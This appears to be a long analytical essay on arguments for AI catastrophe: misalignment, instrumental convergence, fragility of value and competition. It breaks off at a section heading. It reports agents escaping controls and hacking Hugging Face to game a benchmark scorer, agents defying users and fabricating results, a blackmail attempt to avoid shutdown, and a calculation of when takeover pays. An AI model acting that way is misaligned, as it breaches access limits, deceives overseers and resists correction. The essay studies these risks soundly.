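In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He thinks people who reason from general principles underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. In particular, he says, they assume that a system will pursue a single goal with complete consistency. He takes Anthropic's research to suggest that models instead absorb many human-like personas from the text they first learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

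Amodei nevertheless keeps what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic position. In this version, AI systems develop many strange behaviours for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. As systems become more capable, the destructive ones could threaten humanity. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, take a moral principle to a monstrous extreme, or develop something like a paranoid personality. Amodei's argument doesn't require predicting which of these will happen, only that training is complicated enough to go wrong in many such ways and that developers may discover some of them too late.

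This version is easier to defend than the argument from counting or from evolution, because it rests on failures that researchers have observed. Its weakness is that it gives no indication of how large the risk is. To use invented numbers, suppose that training contains 1,000 independent traps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a catastrophic fault that nobody catches. The chance of at least one is

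1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰,

or about 9.5 percent. If better safeguards caught nine out of ten of those faults, it would be about 1 percent. Amodei's argument is compatible with both figures, and with much higher or lower ones. He considers the risk serious but thinks the chances of overcoming it are good. As the head of a company that builds these systems, he has a commercial reason to think so, though he also has little reason to publicize his own models' failures.

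Amodei answers the objection that these failures occur only in artificial experiments that lead a model into misbehaving. He replies that real training may do the same, and that developers may recognize the trap only in retrospect. The experiment with cheating supports him because it used real environments. He adds that traps are especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems will then have many more possible actions, including ways to hide what they are doing. This makes his moderate version rely partly on the premise that practice on weaker systems is insufficient.

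### What alignment difficulty supports without speed

The evidence makes it quite likely that some capable systems will have goals or dispositions their developers didn't intend. It doesn't support the claim that nearly all of them will, or that the unintended goals and dispositions will always be dangerous. Even if it did, misalignment leads to catastrophe only if nobody corrects it in time.

Suppose that a system has a probability m of being misaligned, that developers notice the fault in time with probability n, and that they successfully repair a fault they have noticed with probability r. The chance that the system remains misaligned is

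m(1 − nr).

Suppose, using invented values, that a system has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned at first (m), and that developers have an 80 percent chance of noticing the fault (n) and a 75 percent chance of repairing it once noticed (r). The probability that the system stays misaligned is then 20 percent. If every system were misaligned at first, it would be 40 percent. The early argument assumed a very fast takeoff, which would leave no time to notice or repair anything, so nr would be close to zero and the probability of uncorrected misalignment would be close to m. Without that assumption, a writer who thinks a dangerous system is 95 percent likely to stay misaligned must believe both that m is at least 95 percent and that developers will almost never find and repair the fault.

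A slower takeoff gives developers more time but doesn't guarantee that they will repair faults faster than new ones appear. Chen's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Some failures may show up only when a system works on its own for days, and studying those could take many long and expensive runs. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. If so, alignment could become harder even if AI progress were gradual.

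That would still explain only why repairs take a long time. Developers who knew that a repair would take two years could wait that long before deploying the system. To explain why they would deploy it anyway, the argument needs a separate premise about what they know or the pressures on them, because neither follows from the difficulty of alignment. They might believe the system was safe because it had passed their tests, as Dubiński's models did, or they might fear that a rival would deploy first.

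## Whether AI systems with wrong goals would seek power

An AI system can have a wrong goal without endangering anyone. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin was misaligned, but the only consequence was a low score. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives another example, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument that unintended goals would lead to humanity losing control therefore needs a reason to expect that systems with many different wrong goals would all come into conflict with people. Instrumental convergence supplies that reason, because it implies that power is worth seeking for most goals, including most wrong ones.

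### Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced AI would try to survive, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal was. Bostrom, whose similar list adds better technology, reasoned that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things because each raises an agent's chance of achieving its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, since it could prove nothing once switched off. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined an extreme case in which an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into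 computing hardware.

This reasoning does not depend on takeoff speed. The theorem prover has the same reason to acquire computers whether it became superhuman in a week or over thirty years. Speed affects whether people notice in time and can stop it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes that AI systems with bad goals might take control rapidly, through extraordinary abilities, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources, which their intelligence makes easier for them to get than for people.

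Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would be useful to them, and this inference is open to question. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad adds that even an agent that does pursue power may want only a little of it. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

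### A choice between one outcome and three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. As a simple example of their result, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads only to outcome A. The second leads to a room from which the agent can choose B, C or D. We know nothing about the agent's goals, so we draw the values of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the second door with probability 3/4. If A is shutdown, the agent has a reason to avoid it under three quarters of the possible goals. With 999 outcomes behind the second door, the proportion would be 99.9 percent.

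The theorem doesn't require a particular distribution. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and 18 of these put the highest value behind the second door. Turner and colleagues count in this way, and say that something holds for "most" goals if, whatever values we start with, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it. They prove, roughly, that if the options behind one choice include a relabelled copy of the options behind another, and the agent has no other route to either set, then the choice with more options is optimal for most goals in this sense.

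They define an agent's power in a position s as the value it could obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward that the best course of action would earn from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over goals. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 1/2 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second, because those are the averages for one draw and for the best of three draws.

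The result depends on how patient the agent is. If γ is zero, the agent cares only about its next step, so it compares A with the room itself, and each is equally likely to be better. The probability of 3/4 applies to an agent so patient that only the final outcome matters.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledged that their theorem covers only agents that act optimally in a finite environment, whereas real systems are rarely optimal. They conjectured but had not proved that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

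### What the example does and doesn't favour

Gallow asked what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He found that such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is consistent with Turner's theorem, as the example shows. If the agent opened the second door and then received B, C or D at random, the door would be worth the average of the three values instead of the best of them, and the chance that it beat A would be 1/2. The extra outcomes matter only because the agent can choose among them later. Gallow accordingly found a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

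That bias need not favour seizing control. Suppose only D involves disempowering humanity. Then D has a 1/4 chance of being the best outcome, the same as shutdown. A defender can reply that taking control is a means rather than a final outcome, and that it would open thousands of further possibilities. Gallow doubts this, because other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without people might contain fewer choices.

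He also shows that keeping options open can conflict with survival. In one case, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

Costs weaken the bias further. Suppose that the values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that opening the second door costs the agent c, perhaps in time or in the risk of a fight. The probability that it is still the better choice is

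3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

This is about 50 percent at a cost of 0.25 and about 27 percent at a cost of 0.5. Some people expect a superintelligence to face very low costs. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this expectation assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. He is right about costs such as time away from a favourite activity. But a stronger agent is less likely to lose a fight, which lowers the cost for an agent with almost any goal that losing would frustrate.

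Gallow's results give more support to another item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. Suppose that an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. If it also cares whether its desires change, there are three possible outcomes, and it keeps its desires in two of them. If the values it assigns to these outcomes are random and independent, it prefers to keep its desires two times out of three. This matters for gradual progress because developers who learn from failures must be able to change a system's goals. Philosophers still dispute the case for goal preservation. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

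Thorstad's most telling use of the formal model replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never leave. In our example, suppose that A becomes nine such states and the agent can choose among them. Only three of the twelve outcomes are now behind the second door, so the probability that the second door is better falls from 75 to 25 percent. If we accept this, developers could make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. If we reply that any sensible agent would regard all nine states as much the same, we are no longer treating the values as independent, and the original 75 percent loses its basis too. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't establish how a real agent divides up the possibilities.

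### Goals that come from training

Thorstad objects more broadly that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit any of them. The same weakness undermined the counting argument for misalignment. If training makes 99 agents in 100 accept shutdown and leaves the last with random values, the share of agents with a reason to resist shutdown falls from 75 percent to 0.75 percent.

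Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Bales and colleagues observe that the objection to assuming random goals also limits what Gallow's findings can show, since he assumed random desires. Whether AI systems would seek power depends on whether it would be useful for the goals they will actually have.

The best reply to Thorstad is that training on long tasks favors agents that first acquire resources. An agent with a 90 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step task finishes the whole task 35 percent of the time. If it first obtains better tools that raise its chance at each step to 95 percent, it finishes 60 percent of the time. On a single-step task, the same tools would raise its success only from 90 to 95 percent. Longer tasks therefore give an agent much more reason to seek access, information or computing power before starting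 work, and reinforcement learning strengthens habits that earn reward.

This reply also allows a better interpretation of the two-door example, in which the random draw describes the tasks in training rather than the agent's final goals. If the best result lies behind the second door in three quarters of the tasks, training will favour agents that open it, even if no developer wanted them to value open doors. Bales and colleagues report a related argument from Carlsmith and Ngo that training a system to do complex tasks may cause it to pursue goals, because pursuing goals helps with those tasks.

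Grace gives two reasons why AI systems with wrong goals might not seek power. First, a system can pursue a goal without taking every effective opportunity to advance it. She imagines AI systems that plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never develop technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because their designers didn't build in that kind of behaviour. Second, customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Both points are plausible, but the demand for AI that can work alone for days makes power-seeking more likely.

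The reply is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems to acquire means that help with their tasks, but a weaker reason to expect them to want power for its own sake, since they no longer need those means once a task is finished. A habit that training rewards within tasks might spread beyond them, as other behaviour did in the emergent misalignment experiments, but that claim needs its own evidence about generalization.

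### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

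According to noze's summary of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 took part in the attack.

Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a benchmark called ExploitGym. In August, METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, wrote that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. Fortune and METR differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face, but in both accounts they broke in to get a better score.

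This is strong evidence that capable agents sometimes seek unauthorized access because it helps with a task. They did so without being given power as a final goal, and the behaviour arose in trained systems rather than in a model with random values. Hundreds of these agents also coordinated over an unauthorized channel, which bears on whether many AI systems could act together. But they were similar agents with a shared, narrow aim, working on the same benchmark, so they had much more reason to cooperate than systems with conflicting goals would have.

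The incident is poor evidence that the models have a stable aim of gaining power. An agent with that aim would try to keep its access after the test, seek control even in tasks where control didn't help, or accept a lower score for more control. A model could be interested in the scorer without doing any of these things. The test also measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, so we can't assume the same models would break into other companies while booking flights or editing documents.

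A posting of the report on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the action malicious. Thorstad had argued that language models understand morality well enough to avoid the crude errors of older systems. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The agent's refusal fits his view, but 700 agents took part, so moral understanding, if they had it, did not reliably restrain them.

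The findings about motive are provisional. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) says the company found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, so the investigation left out the period when it formed. noze reports that METR also found spoofing in 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, which makes it harder to infer motives from what the agents wrote. A better test would be to run the same models again and give them the scorer's code. If they still broke in, curiosity about the scorer could not be the whole explanation. METR has asked for outside investigators to be given enough access to run experiments like this.

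METR has recorded 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). The problem is therefore not confined to one test, but we can't tell how common such behaviour is without a count of all the tasks that agents completed. Fabricating a result is also not a way of seeking power, although it may come from the same drive to finish a task.

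Older experiments come closer to the behaviour Bostrom described. Cappelen and colleagues cite one in which a model planned to replace a competitor's parameters with its own, and another in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to prevent its shutdown. These show that models can produce plans for self-preservation, but researchers had arranged the situations to give them the opportunity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, called the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and thought it might be the last such warning.

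### How much power an AI would seek

If agents do pursue power as a means, it is unclear how far they would go. Thorstad notes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. People hold back partly because they fear failure, but also because they care about one another, fairness and the law. An agent might also stop seeking power early if its goal is easily satisfied or if it cares only about the near future.

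Cappelen and colleagues accept that instrumental convergence may not push AI systems nearly as far as destroying humanity. One critic compared AI systems to countries, which seek power and have conflicting goals but seldom annihilate one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence restrains countries, and that it works only between powers of roughly comparable strength. They also suggest that developers might constantly replace AI systems and frustrate their goals, and that under such hostile conditions a moderate desire for self-preservation would be more likely to end in catastrophe.

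The point about hostile conditions assumes that AI systems would object to replacement, which a well-trained system might not. The point about deterrence is stronger, and it doesn't require a fast takeoff. Resistance from people can deter an AI system from seizing power, but the deterrent weakens as the gap between AI and people widens, however slowly. In the two-door example, lowering the penalty from 0.5 to zero raises the agent's chance of opening the second door from 27 to 75 percent without any change in its goals. A system that people could no longer deter would hold back only if it cared enough about them, which would depend on how accurately training had taught it human values.

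## Whether small errors in values lead to very bad outcomes

Training might give an AI system values that are close to human ones but not the same. According to the fragility of value thesis, leaving out a small part of human values would make the resulting future nearly worthless. People often confuse this thesis with the premise that alignment is difficult, which is about how likely developers are to miss the values they aim for, rather than how bad the outcome of a near miss would be.

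Suppose that developers have a 90 percent chance of giving an AI exactly the right values and a 10 percent chance of making a small error. If value is fragile, so that a small error destroys all the value of the future, the expected loss is 10 percent. If a small error destroys only 1 percent of that value, the expected loss is 0.1 percent. When a small error is certain, these losses rise to 100 percent and 1 percent. So a writer who expects small errors has to assume that value is fragile to conclude that the outcome will be catastrophic, while a writer who expects large errors may not.

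### Yudkowsky's thought experiments

Yudkowsky stated the thesis in a 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*, which claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality. He imagines several minds that each lack one part of human values. A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.) He claims that more than one of the possible omissions would be fatal by itself, but not that all of them would be.

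Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not see endless repetition as a mistake, because it would judge by its own goals, which repetition satisfies. He also doesn't expect every successful mind to develop boredom just because boredom is useful. An efficient agent explores until it finds a good option and then mostly sticks to it, whereas people want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. Some critics would happily leave the future to alien minds. Yudkowsky would also welcome a galaxy full of beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks that the wish for such variety is itself a human value, and that the variety would not come about unless some powerful agent wanted it.

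These are good replies to the idea that intelligence corrects values, but they do less to show that small errors in values lead to very bad outcomes. In each example, Yudkowsky removes one value completely and gives the resulting mind control of everything. The examples don't show what would happen if the AI valued novelty slightly too little or had to share control with others.

### A theorem about omitted goods

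Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when it is ruinous to leave something people value out of an AI's objective. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. People give an AI a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the AI increases it as far as resources allow.

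Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

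Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score. This needn't be a disaster, because the lowest possible values might be tolerable.

Their main theorem concerns the cases where it isn't. Let s be a state of the world, U(s) its utility to people, and C(s) ≤ 0 the limit on resources. Choose any level of utility u, however low. If the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, maximizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility down to u or below. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states with

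C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

To prove this, suppose the set is compact, so that one of its states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the AI can lower an omitted attribute further and raise one in the proxy, which gives a higher score than any state in the set. An AI that maximizes the proxy must therefore end up outside the set, where utility is below u. The condition holds, for example, if the return on spending more on any good shrinks towards zero, the benefits and costs of different goods simply add together, and no good becomes almost free.

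Leaving some attributes out of a system's objective leads to a very bad outcome only if those attributes can fall very low. In the content example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero. The best arrangement sets each to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only two sets those two to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. It loses 29 percent of the possible value, which is bad but far from a total loss.

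### Two goods and ten units of resources

A smaller example shows more clearly which errors matter. Suppose people divide ten units of resources between two goods, x and y, and the value of the result is ln x + ln y. The best split is five units each, which gives a value of 3.22. The table shows what happens if an optimizer weights x correctly but gives y too little weight. A logarithmic value of zero doesn't mean the outcome is worthless, so the last column gives the resources a perfect optimizer would need to do equally well.

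| Weight given to y | Units of y | Value | Equivalent resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
| Half | 3.33 | 3.10 | 9.4 |
| One tenth | 0.91 | 2.11 | 5.7 |
| One hundredth | 0.10 | −0.02 | 2.0 |
| None, with a floor of 0.01 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.6 |

An optimizer that gives y half its proper weight wastes 6 percent of the resources. One that gives y a tenth of its proper weight wastes 43 percent, a serious but not total loss. One that omits y wastes 94 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the floor on y then lowers the value by another 2.3.

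If the value were x + y instead, omitting y would lose nothing, because ten units of x would be as good as any mixture. So value is fragile only if it depends on goods that can't replace each other. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive because no amount of pleasure seems to make up for a complete lack of novelty or of contact with reality.

Small errors in values also lead to very bad outcomes only if nobody restrains the optimizer. Suppose we start with two units of x and eight of y, and the optimizer wants only x. As it converts y into x, the value rises from 2.77 to 3.22 at the even split, falls back to 2.77 when two units of y remain, and ends at −2.30 when almost no y is left. People who checked after every unit could stop the optimizer at the even split, but if it converted almost all of the y between two checks, they would discover the loss only after it had happened.

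Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general version of this. One remedy is for people to regularly replace the proxy with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most. An AI that doesn't waste resources will then keep improving the world until no attribute in the proxy matters more than the most important one outside it. This only works if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its objective. Another remedy is to have the AI leave every omitted attribute unchanged, though this is hard to specify when nobody can list them all.

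Takeoff speed matters because of the condition about reaction time. In a takeoff lasting days, people would have no time to replace the proxy, so a single omission could be fatal. If progress is gradual, the theorem implies disaster only with a further premise about why people would fail to correct the omission.

An AI might also have an extra goal rather than a missing one. If it has ten units of resources and values paperclips in the same logarithmic way as x and y, it gives each a third, and people do as well as they would with 6.7 units. But if every paperclip is worth as much to it as the last, it maximizes ln x + ln y + z, where z is the number of paperclips and each costs one unit. It spends one unit on x, one on y and the rest on paperclips, whether it has ten units or a million. An extra goal can therefore be nearly as harmful as a missing one if it has no diminishing returns for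 the AI.

*On the fragility of values* is more optimistic about extra goals, under an assumption about how they compare in scale with human values. It concludes more generally that values are fairly robust once somebody has spelled them out completely, and fragile only in their initial definition. The table partly supports this, since getting a weight wrong does much less harm than leaving out a good. But whether an error counts as an omission depends on how finely we describe the goods. For example, an AI that gives "happiness" its full weight may still have a concept of happiness that leaves out contact with reality.

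In reply, one reader pointed out that an AI could produce something good without aiming at it, just as the modern economy produces a great deal of carbon dioxide as a by-product. This is most plausible for good things that are useful to the AI, so knowledge would probably survive, but music might not.

### Whether training leaves values out

Grace doubts that a trained system would make the kind of error in Yudkowsky's examples, such as leaving boredom out of human values. She argues that human faces are "fragile" in his sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal, but AI systems that learn to generate faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. She suspects that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people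 kept Yudkowsky's conclusion after the method changed. She also couldn't think of a slight difference in values that might exist after extensive training and would be an absolute disaster.

Grace expects a trained system to give y, one of the two goods, somewhat too little weight rather than none. She makes an exception for schemers, but their real values could be almost anything, so they are not a case of small error.

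Her comparison has a weakness, because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, which may be very unlike the training examples. This is the idea behind "extremal Goodhart", which Carlsmith discusses in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. Two measures of value may agree closely on familiar options but diverge in the much larger space that a powerful optimizer searches. The option that looks best by the slightly wrong measure may then be no better than a random one by the right measure.

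Suppose options have a true value between 0 and 10, and an AI's measure of that value is almost exact, except that it overrates one option in a million by between a hundred and a million points. An AI that considers a hundred options has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering an overrated one, but an AI that considers a billion will encounter about a thousand and choose the most overrated. If the errors are unrelated to true value, its choice will on average be no better than a random option.

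But if the measure is never wrong by more than one point, the option the AI chooses is always within two points of the best, however many it considers. So we need to know how large the errors in a trained system's values can be when it searches far beyond the situations it was trained on. Grace's evidence about faces concerns typical errors and the argument for fragility concerns the largest ones, but neither establishes how large those errors would be. Carlsmith also says that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

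Image recognition offers some evidence on both sides. Image models make mistakes on specially designed pictures that would not fool a person. But as Carlsmith notes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike those in training. He thinks AI systems with alien motivations might be similar, and is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motivations in systems smarter than people. His caution seems right, because a system that plans itself searches for unusual options, while an image model only classifies the pictures it receives.

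### Understanding human values and acting on them

An AI may fail to do what people want because they specified it badly or because the AI isn't motivated to do it. Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made the first problem easier, and that MIRI used to think both were hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares described how Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because Mickey left out everything else he cared about. Soares called the story "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI.

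OpenAI's GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what its users meant, and it could judge outcomes almost as well as an ordinary person. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", instead of having to write one themselves. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the system's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the system's predictions. His reason, given in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, is that experience corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a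 goal that fits the training cases and diverges from human values elsewhere.

Other participants argued about how useful a model's understanding would be. One pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short specification of human values, and nobody thinks it helps with alignment. Others answered that a stranger is slower than the AI and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not share them. In the most useful reply, a participant granted that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent, but said the important question is whether much more powerful systems would still do so when they optimized much harder.

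Barnett has the better case about the forecasts. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to use language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky liked someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English" and said he would try to remember it. But Yudkowsky is right that understanding and motivation are different, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that a model's grasp of morality may not restrain it.

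An AI is therefore now much less likely to leave out a value such as boredom or freedom because nobody thought to mention it. The evidence does less to rule out a system that understands these values but gives them no weight. Developers couldn't discover that fault in its motivation by asking the system what people value.

### Whether people's values differ too much

If small differences between an AI's values and ours are ruinous, small differences between people's values should be too. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a life of optimal experiences in a machine, or who see nothing wrong with endlessly repeating the best experience. Yudkowsky's examples seem to imply that a future built on these friends' values would be worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each fill the universe with something the other thinks has no value. A person might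 not even trust their later self if reading a book had slightly changed their values.

We could avoid this conclusion if people's values would become nearly the same after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has adequately defended. Grace suspects that even one person could reach somewhat different values depending on how the reflection went. She infers that human values cover a region, and that leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to another person.

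Carlsmith thinks that many people, even with complete control, would create a far better future than an AI that only makes paperclips, and he doesn't believe that most would create a worthless one. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable, and anyone who argues that value is fragile must explain why an AI's differences would not be. They could point out that people share bodies, genes and upbringings that AI systems don't. But the explanation has to rely on facts about AI, because the general argument about extreme optimization applies to people too.

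He also suggests that the danger depends as much on the balance of power as on values. People live together despite their differences partly because nobody can rearrange the whole world to suit themselves. But he warns that having many AI systems might not solve the problem, because systems with different goals, such as making staples and making thumbtacks, may bargain with each other and leave people with nothing.

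A commenter replied that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, which seems false. This is a good objection to the idea that any difference in values is harmful, though the commenter acknowledged that the result could be different if AI systems formed a coalition against people. Newcomers to a human society usually benefit from trading with everyone else, and they can't safely ignore its laws. These incentives to trade and obey the law, like deterrence, weaken as AI becomes more powerful relative to people.

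### Near misses and cruder failures

By 2025 Yudkowsky himself relied less on the thesis that value is fragile. In a remark quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he said that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "does not go very hard" on fragility, because current methods are too crude to produce a close miss, such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not about music and freedom. He expects training to get some parts of the intended goals roughly right in the situations it covers, but he expects the outcome that best satisfies the resulting goals elsewhere to be very different from what developers hoped. He had moved in this direction by 2022. In a passage from *AGI Ruin* that Barnett quotes, he wrote that he called alignment difficult because, with existing techniques, developers were not on course to build even an AI that was less than almost certain to kill everyone.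 He did not mean that it was hard to meet the much higher standards of giving an AI exact human values or being absolutely certain that it would not kill everyone.

Part of the old argument still applies to this cruder failure, which also depends on a powerful optimizer finding extreme outcomes outside the range of its training. But Yudkowsky no longer assumes that the AI's values would otherwise be nearly right. If he is right about current methods, the argument for catastrophe has to depend on how far training leaves the AI's values from the intended ones, and the claim that small errors lead to very bad outcomes adds little to it.

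Fragility therefore probably isn't the premise that the restatements share. "Gradual Disempowerment" is about people losing influence, and it doesn't require any AI to have nearly human values. Christiano's *What failure looks like* comes closest to relying on fragility, because its AI systems pursue what people can measure and neglect the rest, much like the content service. But the neglected part could be most of what people care about, so his scenario doesn't depend on small errors being fatal.

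The thesis has a larger role in Carlsmith's last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was nearly certain of this premise, but the superforecasters gave it only 40 percent, so becoming certain of it would multiply their overall estimate by 2.5. Someone who expects AI systems to take control but run the world fairly well could come to accept the premise because of the thesis. They could also accept it without the thesis, since permanently losing control of the future might be a catastrophe even under a fairly benevolent AI.

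Fragility could also give an AI a stronger motive to take over. Suppose a system cares only about the outcome, and values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and a future run by people at h. It gains by trying if its chance of success exceeds h percent. If small differences in values make the outcome only slightly worse, h might be 90, and the system would need to be more than 90 percent sure of winning. If value is fragile, a human future might be nearly worthless to the AI, just as its future would be to us. With h at 1, even a 2 percent chance would be enough. A system certain of success would gain by trying in either case. Fragility therefore matters most while takeover is still difficult, a period that would last longer if progress were gradual.

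Slower progress also gives developers more time to bring an AI's values close to human ones, so AIs with only small errors in their values would become more common, and the harm from such errors would matter more. People would have more time to notice what they had left out of a system's objective and change the objective before the system had reduced anything to its minimum. That might mean slowing down or withdrawing a system that was still useful and profitable while rivals kept using theirs.

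## Whether competition forces the deployment of unsafe systems

Gradual progress gives developers time to repair a faulty AI system before they deploy it, but competition may stop them from using that time. If a less careful rival is three months behind with a similar system, a company that spends six months on repairs may lose its customers and investors to that rival. Competitive pressure is this incentive to deploy a system before anyone knows it is safe.

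Some writers use competition only to explain why developers would release misaligned systems that they could have fixed. Others make the stronger claim that competition could cause humanity to lose control of its future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

### A race between two teams

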